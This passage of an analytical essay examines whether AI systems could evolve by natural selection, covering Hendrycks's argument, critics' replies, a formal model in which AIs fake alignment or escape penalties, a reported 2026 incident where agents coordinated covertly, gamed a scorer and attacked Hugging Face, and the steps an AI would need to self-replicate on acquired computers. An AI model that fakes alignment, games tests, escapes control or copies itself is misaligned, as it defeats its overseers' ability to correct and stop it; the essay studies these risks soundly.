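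The foresight could also belong to the evolving system rather than a breeder. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that meets those needs. The variation would be thoroughly directed, but selection would still depend on survival in the open environment.

People can also control reproduction without foreseeing the result. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has an aim, from unconscious selection, in which people simply keep their best animals and gradually change the breed without meaning to. Control of copying and choice of traits are therefore separate questions:

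| | Somebody chooses the traits | Nobody chooses the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control copying | AlphaEvolve; modern plant breeding | Old farm breeds changed by unconscious selection |
| Humans do not control copying | An AI system that plans its own successors | Feral animals |

### Tierra

The standard laboratory example of undirected selection is Tierra, a simulated computer built by the ecologist Thomas Ray. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he started it with a single program of 80 instructions. This ancestor found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory that size, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Its copies then reproduced in the same way.

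Ray gave the programs no task and did not score them. Every program received a share of processor time. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs, starting mainly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Random changes to memory and mistakes in copying supplied the variation.

Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. A single mutation could produce them by turning a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The mutant's offspring ended there, so they lacked the copying routine. They could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run one another's code, so they used the routine of a full-length neighbour. These parasites had an advantage because 45 instructions take little more than half as long to copy as the ancestor's 80.

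The parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce, and then declined. Resistant hosts spread, but new parasites of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. Hyper-parasites then appeared. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. Some later programs could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and cheats of 27 instructions exploited their cooperation.

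*The artificial life lesson* distinguishes these parasites from GenProg's tricks. GenProg's users gave it a badly specified goal, whereas Tierra had no goal. Evolution in Tierra was "undirected" in the sense that nobody chose the traits, but Ray still had a great deal of influence over them through his design of the environment. Parasites could exist only because he let programs run each other's code, and short programs did well partly because he gave all programs limited time.

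Tierra was also contained. Its programs used an instruction set that only the simulated computer could run, not the real machine hosting it. The programs reproduced without Ray's control, but he could stop the simulation whenever he liked. Müller and colleagues draw on such experiments when they argue that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and parasitism even in very simple systems. The experiments are good evidence of what undirected selection can produce, but not of whether an AI system could support itself outside a container.

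### Dogs, cats and open-weight models

Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred many dogs for meekness and killed those that attacked humans, but they have also bred fighting dogs for aggression. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about weapons. A military AI system selected for lethality would be fully domesticated in their sense, because humans would control its reproduction.

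House cats are harder to classify. The great majority choose their own mates, so biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete. They still live peacefully with people, which shows that an animal does not immediately become dangerous when people stop controlling its reproduction. A reader of Boudry's essay similarly pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits that humans bred into their ancestors.

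An escaped AI model might likewise stay docile for some time. It would not change as long as its copies were exact. If the copies varied, docility would last only as long as it helped them spread, or at least did not hinder them. Traits that are not under selection tend to decay, as they did in Hintze's language models.

The sharpest disagreement concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can train these models further, merge them and share the results. Müller and colleagues argue that copying and modifying these models is so easy, and so many people are selecting among them, that the situation "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many people can still be breeding. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties through separate and often unconscious decisions, with no central programme.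 He adds that users' varied preferences should make all models less likely to converge on one type, just as owners with different preferences bred many types of dog.

Boudry is right about each act of copying, because a person downloads the model and has a reason for keeping it. But users' varied preferences cancel out only where they conflict. Suppose a trait, perhaps the ability to run on cheap hardware, makes a model 5 per cent more likely to be copied, whatever the user wants it for. After 100 rounds of copying, the ratio of models with the trait to models without it will have grown about 130-fold, and a variant that began as one in 1,000 will make up 12 per cent of the total. Models can converge in this way without any user intending it.

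Control has also weakened, which the comparison with farmers partly hides. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it has published the weights, neither it nor any other breeder can recall them. Open-weight models belong in the breeder scenario for now, but nobody can stop the breeding as a whole.

### Selection by a market

Markets also select without a central plan. Müller and colleagues point out that selection acts at several stages of a system's life. A developer may favour docile models, while the platforms that use them favour engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that humans are still breeding these systems for traits that humans value. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and their reasons can be explained without evolutionary theory.

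The cigarette comparison fits a company that sets out to make its chatbot habit-forming. It fits less well when a company tests two versions and keeps the one that people use for longer. If each update increases the time people spend with the chatbot by 2 per cent, 20 updates will increase it by 49 per cent. The winning versions may flatter their users, even though nobody at the company decided that they should. This is an example of Darwin's unconscious selection, in which humans control the copying but do not choose the trait.

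Müller and colleagues ask "who was controlling whom" when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry finds the question misleading, since one could as easily claim that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. Boudry's argument is stronger, because a company can withdraw a product however attached its customers are, and a regulator can force it to do so. The product cannot copy itself in the meantime.

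### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents acted well outside human control. OpenAI had set them cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible, in separate environments that were meant to be isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

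About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, reports that they developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to other agents.

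None of this is reproduction. OpenAI's evaluation started the agents, and giving another agent a task does not create a descendant. The agents differed in what they were doing and had read, but these findings do not show that some kinds of agent left more copies of themselves than others, so Lewontin's second and third conditions remain unmet. Using more computers would count as replication only if the agents ran new copies of themselves there. A reader of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* nevertheless described the agents' use of temporary computing environments as a replication strategy, and argued that the incident had collapsed the boundary between domesticated and feral systems.

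The agents' tools and tricks are a better candidate for Darwinian selection. Agents shared them, others could reuse them, and a useful trick could outlast the agent that invented it. Techniques spread among people in a similar way. To show that selection occurred, an investigator would have to trace different versions of a tool and find that agents copied some more often than others.

Training may also have passed the habit of looking for notes on to later agents. Shivam reports that agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. If runs that used the notes earned higher rewards, OpenAI's updates to the weights would have made the model more likely to look for notes in future. OpenAI would then have been acting as a breeder, using a faulty score to select.

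Some agents apparently gave up their own success for the group's. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Bees evolved to sacrifice themselves for their hive because doing so helps relatives who carry the same genes to reproduce. The agent lost no offspring by failing its task. Its behaviour is important evidence about how agents cooperate, but it is not a sign that altruism had evolved among them.

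The evidence has serious gaps. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of a two-month episode. The investigators also relied on an AI model to read the records. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous", and the investigators were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

On present evidence, the incident was unauthorised action by a group of agents and involved no evolution. It was still serious. Cotra wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier. She could be right even if no agent has descendants, because a large group of capable agents can do great harm within one generation.

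### Moving from one scenario to the other

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for five properties that together would let them evolve:

- The system can create new instances of itself without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later instances.
- Something changes those features, such as rewriting or further training.
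- Some variants do better than others, whether by earning rewards, attracting users or evading detection.
- The system can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or rented computers.

The Hugging Face agents had at least some access to the outside world, a score to pursue, and shared tools that could outlast a single run. They have not been shown to copy themselves without human help, which is the most important property for the move to an ecosystem scenario, because people can stop a lineage that depends on them for every copy. Müller and colleagues point to recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, but accept that this is not yet a result of evolution.

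Escape alone would not start evolution, because something would also have to change the copies. An agent that can rewrite its own prompts and tools could make these changes itself. Rana and Singh cite one existing system, Continual Harness, that revises its prompt, skills and memory while it runs. A feral agent of this kind would only need to pass its revisions on to its copies.

Boudry thinks AI systems will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. But he thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close the danger is when they compare it to the outbreak of COVID-19. The virus came from a lineage that had been spreading among animals for a very long time, whereas people have always selected AI systems for other purposes. Müller and colleagues agree that evolvable AI may still be at an early stage. But an AI system may not need such a long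 history in the wild, since an agent trained to write software and manage servers has already learned much of what it would need to spread.

Breeding AI systems could weaken human control over them. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts AI with farm animals, which people bred for traits that did not affect their ability to control the animals' reproduction. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might affect their ability to control how the systems reproduce. Boudry objects that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. But programming skill, unlike chess skill, is useful for obtaining a server or copying a file. As Boudry says, greater ability does not make a system inclined to escape, but it does remove an obstacle for a system that already is, or for a person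 who wants to release it.

Humans could also gradually lose control of AI systems that never escape. Müller and colleagues list agents that reward and deploy themselves among the trends that worry them. Suppose a company's agents write changes to their own code, automatic tests approve the changes, and software releases whatever passes. The company owns every computer and can still halt the process. But if its engineers stop examining the releases, the versions best at passing the tests and getting deployed will become common. The engineers will have a reason to intervene only after something has visibly gone wrong.

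## The argument that selection favours AIs over humans

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has made the best-known case that evolution could cost humans control of AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he rests it on two claims. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. With the supporting steps written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

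1. AI populations meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition among companies and among militaries makes this selection strong enough to weaken human safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish traits.
4. AIs will come to exceed humans in ability.
5. The most influential AIs will therefore be both selfish and more able than humans, so humans may lose control.

The conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Hendrycks says that evolutionary forces "could" have this effect, and that unprecedented global coordination could end the competition that drives them. He doesn't expect a single machine to seize power overnight. In his illustrative story, companies first let AIs write emails, then run advertising campaigns, and later hire staff and control bank accounts. After months without errors, the companies stop checking the AIs' work, and rivals that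 keep checking fall behind. Agents told to avoid getting caught also outcompete those told to obey the law.

### What Hendrycks means by selfishness

Hendrycks defines selfishness and altruism by their effects, so neither requires an intention. Selfish behaviour increases the spread of an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic behaviour increases the spread of someone else's. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense because their mother becomes ready to mate sooner and he fathers more cubs.

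The definition is broad. An AI that takes over a clerk's job is often selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of humans. So is a chatbot that says "ouch", if that makes people reluctant to delete it, or a system that helps engineers build better AIs that they understand less well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

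Such a broad definition makes the third premise easier to defend, but the premise then gives less support to the conclusion. By the same standard, the steam drill in the American legend of John Henry was selfish because it replaced men who drilled by hand, yet people never lost control of steam drills. Hendrycks acknowledges that many evolving things, such as car designs, pose no comparable danger because they are not agents. For humans to lose control of AI agents, the agents would need more specific traits, such as evading shutdown or deceiving their overseers. Anyone making the argument has to show that selection favours those traits, not just products that replace workers.

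### Why altruism towards humans might not last

Altruism evolves in nature. Vampire bats share blood with group members that have failed to feed, and worker bees die defending their hive. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations for altruism and argues that none of the mechanisms they describe would protect humans for long.

Some animals help others because they can expect help in return, or because a good reputation brings help from third parties. Humans could repay AIs only while AIs still needed something from them. Similarly, people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer them.

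Kin selection is no more likely to make AIs help humans. A gene for helping relatives can spread if rb > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related, b the offspring the recipient gains and c the offspring the helper loses. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so the help must bring a sibling more than two offspring for each one the helper loses. (Hendrycks states this condition backwards, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) AIs would be related to each other and not to humans, so kin selection would make them favour each other. Competition between groups would have a similar effect, because a group made up only of AIs would do better than one that also supported humans who contributed nothing.

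An intelligent AI might also work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise pleasure might replace humans with machines that felt more of it.

Reciprocity matters most for the rest of the dispute, because Hendrycks concedes that it could work for a while. He is also more hopeful about incentives, artificial consciences and institutions, which he proposes as remedies.

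### What selection acts on

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept the first premise in its minimal form. Hendrycks counts the reuse of an architecture or a dataset as inheritance, even when developers train a model from scratch, because the Price equation requires only that successive versions resemble each other.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has a more basic objection. Boudry quotes him as writing that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures". When a developer keeps one training procedure and abandons another, no running system has had to survive anything. Drexler adds that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so it may contain no lasting individual that could have an interest in surviving.

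He is right about training, but the objection is weaker against selection after release, when users and companies keep some whole models and abandon others. Selection also doesn't need long-lived individuals. Boudry and Friederich point out that the "selfish" entities in Dawkins's theory of evolution are stretches of DNA that persist through many bodies, and that organisms are too short-lived to fill that role. Weights, prompts and tools could likewise outlast the agents that use them.

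Even so, the features that become common will be the ones that get weights or prompts copied, and these need not include a tendency to resist shutdown. A training method that produces more accurate models, for example, spreads among developers even though it has no means of resisting replacement. Drexler's objection doesn't refute the first premise, but that premise alone gives little reason to fear that AIs will fight to stay alive.

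### The direction of competition

Hendrycks supports the second premise with examples from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and its makers could not inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then acquired abilities that nobody had planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks argues that developers gave up some understanding and control at each step to get better performance, and that competition will push them to give up more.

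Boudry and Friederich agree that competition is intense but deny that it favours selfishness. Buyers decide which products succeed, and regulators can restrict what companies sell. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards. In the popular version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry applies the argument to rival governments, which want powerful weapons but not ones that would attack them.

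Hendrycks had anticipated this reply in an appendix. He argues that people who seem to be choosing freely often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If one company breeds unselfish agents and they perform worse, another company will sell selfish ones. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, whoever makes the decisions.

Whether competition favours a bad trait depends on how much business it brings in and how often it is punished. Suppose agents with loose constraints win 3 per cent more business each year than strict ones, but a scandal occasionally cuts their whole product line to a tenth of its size. The loose agents gain ground in the long run only if the chance of a scandal is below about 1.3 per cent a year.

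Aviation had an advantage here because a crash is public, kills the airline's own customers and usually has a cause that investigators can find. An AI agent that cuts corners for its owner may harm only other people, and its owner then has little reason to get rid of it. Buyers also want agents that obey them, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone else can control those agents.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. They answer that wide use will subject AI systems to many different tests and requirements, and they see no reason why these would favour selfishness. Their answer seems right for open disobedience, which no customer wants, but it is less convincing for traits that help sell a product and also weaken oversight, such as the ability to work for long periods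 without supervision.

### Whether selection makes AIs selfish

Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the third premise. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In their view, he shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which the breeding of meek dogs also meets, but then draws conclusions that hold only for undirected selection. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between breeding and natural selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology but argue that the distinction is essential for predicting what AIs will be like.

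They are right that the third premise is false as a general rule, but they allow an exception for things that people copy without much thought, such as superstitions and catchy tunes. These can spread even if they do people no good, and treating them as selfish can help explain why. The exception may also cover flattering chatbots that people keep using without thinking about which traits their use encourages.

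Selfish traits might also survive breeding if an AI understood how people were selecting it and concealed whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so concealment cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They also know of no compelling reason to expect that selfishness would build up gradually without developers selecting against it.

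The charge of circularity is too strong, because a population can evolve to pass a test without having any motive to hide. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop replicating when they were given the test inputs. But those organisms were already competing to replicate, and the hidden trait helped them do it. If developers make all the copies, a hidden trait escapes removal but spreads only if it also leads people to copy the system more. An AI that exaggerates its own achievements could spread in this way, but a secret desire to escape would not help an AI spread until it acted on that desire.

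### Ability and control

The fourth premise is a forecast about technology and has little to do with evolution. Boudry and Friederich think it would be foolish to suppose that nothing could surpass human intelligence. Hendrycks supports the premise partly by comparing hardware. Processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so he suggests that an AI could have the equivalent of 11 days to think about each second of a negotiation. This comparison is misleading because a large language model needs billions of operations to produce a single word. His other reasons are better. Software can multiply without limit, never tires, and can coordinate in far larger groups than people can.

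Müller and colleagues rely on this premise when they warn that developers are selecting AIs for abilities that could weaken human control. Boudry gave chess programs as a counterexample, since they far surpass human players but remain easy to control.

Chess programs are this easy to control because, by Boudry and Friederich's own description, their goals are confined to the game and they have no model of what they are, how people made them or how they affect the world. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do have such a model, because those systems will be more powerful. Chess programs are therefore weak evidence about how easily people could control a system whose model includes its own off switch.

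### A different argument for self-preservation

Hendrycks's argument relies on selection, which needs a population and some form of inheritance but no reasoning. It is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Steve Omohundro set out a version of this idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the popular version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Russell's coffee-fetching robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it were the only robot ever built, because it has a task to finish.

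The two arguments also predict different behaviour. Hendrycks notes that a system shaped by selection might sacrifice itself for its relatives, or give up some power in order to create offspring. It might also vary its offspring so that a single weakness would not destroy them all. A system reasoning from a fixed goal would do these things only if they served the goal. Bostrom's example is an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks doubts that such an AI would do well against competitors that lacked this senseless obsession.

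Human control over copying therefore counters the evolutionary argument but not the argument from instrumental convergence. A model that had never left its developer's computers could still resist shutdown because it was in the middle of a long task. Boudry separately replies that the goals people give to machines are narrow and depend on context, unlike the permanent drives of evolved animals, and that a language model does nothing until somebody asks it to. This description fits a chatbot fairly well, but it is less accurate for an agent that works towards an objective for hours or days. His co-author Friederich became less worried about evolution while they were writing their paper, but still worries about other ways AI could lead to disaster.

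### Cowen's request for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had made a series of verbal arguments when a formal model would have been more useful. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and asked why someone who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent had not built one.

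Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since few employers try to hire them. The second was that people can offer AIs contracts that reward good results, as employers do with staff they cannot watch all the time. Economic theory suggests that such contracts can work perfectly if the worker doesn't mind risk. Workers who dislike risk will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If AIs did no useful work, people might stop investing in them.

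The request was reasonable, but Cowen limited both assumptions to the early stages of AI evolution, and Hendrycks fears what happens afterwards, when AIs no longer need people's approval or payment. A useful model has to cover both periods.

### When helping humans pays

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines alignment purely by behaviour. An aligned copy of an AI spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed copy spends all of its resources on replicating itself. Copies that share a policy form a lineage, which passes on the proportion of its activity that is aligned.

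Their first result supports Hendrycks. If an AI's help makes human society richer and better able to run computers, every AI lineage benefits, including those that did not help. Only the helpers bear the burden of helping, so they lose ground to the others. Alignment can spread only if people direct their help towards the AIs that helped them.

In the model, they can do this after a shock, such as a fault in shared software or a power shortage, which hits every copy in a lineage at once. The chance of a shock in each generation is p. People then restore a fraction s of the aligned copies and 1 − s of the self-directed ones. The lineage may also be able to restore copies by itself, and a stands for its capacity to do so as a fraction of the human capacity. If people give no other rewards, selection favours an aligned share of

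f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

where any value below 0 counts as 0 and any value above 1 counts as 1. The table shows some results when a shock occurs in 5 per cent of generations and alignment costs 10 per cent of resources.

| Aligned copies that people restore | Self-directed copies that people restore | AI's own capacity, relative to humans' | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
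| 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 38% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 31% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Alignment works here as insurance against shocks. In the first row, a completely self-directed lineage would die out at the first shock, while a completely aligned one would grow 10 per cent less in every ordinary generation. A mixture does better than either, but only if the copies act independently. If they all did the same thing at once, as copies of one model might, selection would generally favour either complete alignment or none.

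Rewards in ordinary times, which resemble Cowen's contracts, can achieve more. Selection favours complete alignment when (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally produces. If people identify aligned copies correctly 90 per cent of the time (s = 0.9) and alignment reduces what a copy produces by 10 per cent (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough.

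Selection may still favour less alignment than humans need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned AI activity makes the human population grow and self-directed AI activity makes it shrink. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence grows without limit, humans survive in the long run only when more than half of AI activity is aligned. This result applies to AIs that can outgrow humans without human help.

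In the model, AIs that depend entirely on humans to recover from shocks cannot drive humans to extinction. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer machines, so the AI population collapses and the human population recovers. Boudry similarly points out that parasites in nature almost never kill off their host populations, though this comparison is reassuring only while AIs depend on humans.

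### Penalties that reward faking

Humans currently have a more direct form of influence, because they decide which AI systems to run. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty π, which reduces the number of copies left by any system that people judge to be self-directed. People misjudge a system with probability ε. Four types compete under these rules, without shocks or rewards:

| Type | What it does | Copies it leaves, relative to the maximum |
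|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Uses all its resources to replicate | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Helps humans, at cost c | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Pays c_D to look aligned without helping | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Pays c_E to replicate where people cannot penalise it | 1 − c_E |

In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces the number of copies a system leaves by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and people misjudge one system in ten. A penalty of 10 per cent is too weak to favour compliance, because self-directed systems leave 0.910 copies and compliant ones 0.891. At 30 per cent, compliant systems leave the most copies, 0.873. At 90 per cent, they leave 0.819, and systems that use display leave the most, 0.850. Compliance beats all three alternatives only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

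Heavy penalties backfire because they fall on compliant systems that people have misjudged, and never on the fakers. More accurate judgement would solve the problem. In this example, no penalty is too heavy when the error rate is 5 per cent, but no penalty works when it is above about 27 per cent. If faking were less of a burden than complying, selection could never favour compliance, so the relative burden of faking is perhaps the most important number in the example.

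The model also assumes that faking always succeeds. If people caught some of the fakers, heavier penalties would hurt them too and could favour honest systems, so the result does not show that severe punishment is a mistake in general. It still qualifies Boudry and Friederich's confidence in human selection, because breeding produces obedient AIs only if the breeders can tell obedience from a good imitation.

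### When copying no longer depends on humans

Lo and Zhao then remove the penalties, to represent a time when AIs no longer need human permission to replicate. The earlier formula now determines the level of alignment that selection favours, regardless of what people bred before. If people help all AIs equally, selection favours no alignment. Suppose fully aligned AIs make 5 per cent fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, shocks are rare, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. If there are 100 fully aligned copies for each self-directed copy at the start, there will be about 8 for each at the end, because 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.077.

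The change can be much slower if people still give more help to aligned AIs. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share was at least 87 per cent during the first human generation, but it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its long-run values of 48, 20 and 38 per cent. Anyone who judged such a population by its early behaviour would think it much safer than it was.

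These times depend on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao count each cycle of training and deployment as one generation, which takes between three months and a year. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify their own code up to thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. The slowest of the three simulated cases took about 2,200 AI generations, which would last a little over two hours at a thousand generations an hour.

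The favoured share can also fall after human control has ended. Selection switches abruptly from helping humans to self-reliance once a lineage protects itself better by investing in its own repairs. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect, because a fixed amount of human help must cover more copies. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, since the checkers do the work and everyone else shares the benefit.

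Where AIs can grow without humans but human help still influences them, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent of the simulations, human growth raised alignment to the level needed for survival within ten human generations. In another run with fewer early shocks, the AI population grew too quickly and the human population declined towards zero.

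Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the numbers are hard to estimate. They assume, rather than derive, that self-directed AI activity reduces the human population. They also leave out the companies that build and sell AI systems, so their model does not test Hendrycks's claim that competition between companies will erode safety. The model does add to his case a clear account of when reciprocity with humans could hold and how it could end.

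### Which premises survive

| Premise | While humans control copying (breeder scenario) | Once nobody controls it (ecosystem scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| AI populations meet the conditions for selection | Yes, in the minimal sense | Yes, if their copies vary |
| Competition makes selection strong | Often, but buyers and regulators influence its direction | Probably, as AIs compete for computers and money |
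| Selection produces selfish traits | Not in general, though poor tests and careless users can favour some | Yes, unless helping humans continues to pay |
| AIs exceed human ability | Plausible | Plausible |

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, in the ecosystem scenario, superintelligent AIs competing for survival over many generations would probably seek dominance and resist being switched off. In the breeder scenario, the third premise is too weak to support that conclusion. Humans could still lose control there, but for another reason, such as instrumental convergence or a growing dependence on systems that nobody dares to switch off.

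Hendrycks and his critics therefore disagree mainly about whether competition will move AI from the first scenario to the second. Hendrycks thinks companies that supervise their AIs closely will lose to companies that do not. He may well be right, but a company can stop supervising an AI's decisions and still control its copying. Even if an AI made every decision in a business, the owners could shut down the computers it ran on. They would lose control only if the AI could obtain computers, electricity and repairs without them, or if they depended on it too heavily to shut it down.

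## What a machine needs in order to reproduce

To spread without its owners' consent, an AI system would have to make copies of itself and keep them running. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs to copy itself. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, which it picked up and assembled into a copy of itself. He wanted to find out how complex a machine has to be before its descendants can evolve.

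### Von Neumann's automaton

Von Neumann's machine has four parts:

- The constructor reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- The copier duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new description into the new machine.
- The description, on a tape, specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller.

Let A, B and C stand for the constructor, copier and controller, and φ(X) for the description of any machine X. Given φ(X), the constructor builds X. If the tape holds φ(A + B + C), the constructor builds a second A + B + C. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The result is

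A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

which is exactly what von Neumann started with.

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Otherwise the constructor would have to build the tape as well, and the tape would need to contain a description of itself, which would contain another description, and so on without end. The copier avoids this problem because it duplicates the symbols one by one without interpreting them. Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. They use DNA as instructions for making proteins, and they copy it separately before they divide. Von Neumann gave his lectures several years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA.

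This arrangement also determines what offspring inherit. Suppose the tape specifies an arm 10 centimetres long, and an accident changes the figure to 12. The machine's descendants will have 12-centimetre arms, because the copier duplicates the altered tape. If the machine's own arm is damaged, the tape doesn't change, so its descendants can still have normal arms. Damage to the copier is an exception, since a faulty copier can put errors on the tapes it makes.

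Von Neumann also considered a tape that describes an extra device, D, which plays no part in reproduction. Later generations can inherit changes to D, whereas most changes to A, B or C produce a machine that cannot reproduce. Hintze observed something similar in small language models that wrote programs to train their offspring. At first, every mutation was fatal. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the models copied but the computer never ran. One mutation changed "ever" to "evs." in the comments. All 20 of that mutant's offspring carried the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

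Which part of an AI agent corresponds to the tape depends on what the copying process copies. If an agent copies its weights, its prompt and a folder of notes, its copies inherit all three. Anything it has worked out during a task but not written down is like the bent arm, and disappears when the program stops.

### The steps of software reproduction

An agent that can run commands on the computer that holds its weights can copy them as it would any other file. But five things have to happen before the copies become an evolving population:

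1. The system copies its files, including the weights and the program that lets the model act as an agent.
2. It starts the copy on a computer with enough memory and the right software.
3. It obtains that computer by paying for it, breaking into it or persuading somebody to provide it.
4. The copies last long enough to make more copies, even if people try to remove them.
5. The copies differ from one another, and their own copies inherit the differences.

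Copying the files is fairly quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A link that carries a billion bits a second can move it in about 2.2 hours. If every copy sent out another every 2.2 hours, there would be more than 1,000 copies within a day.

The supply of suitable computers limits the spread of a trillion-weight model far more than copying time does. An H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model's weights alone would need eight. Hintze puts the price of renting one H200 for two days at $100 to $200. One copy of the model would therefore cost $400 to $800 a day to run, and 1,000 copies would need 8,000 chips and cost at least $400,000 a day.

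Whether the copies multiply also depends on how quickly people shut them down. If each copy starts a new one every ten days on average but lasts only five days, the average copy leaves half a successor, and after ten generations a population of 1,000 has shrunk to about one. If copies last 20 days, each leaves two successors and the population grows. Defenders can therefore eliminate the population without finding every copy at once, provided that the copies don't become harder to find.

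The copies also have to be able to reproduce. In one of Hintze's experiments, the program chose parents only by how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its offspring filled 99 of the 100 places in generation 17 with them. None of those offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

An AI agent can pass on differences most easily through the prompts, notes and code around its model, which it can edit in seconds. Passing on new weights by training each copy from scratch is much slower. Hintze estimates that, even for a model with only 600 million weights, training a copy with about two thirds of its parent's knowledge would take 10 to 16 days on one chip. Making 100 such copies on a single consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years.

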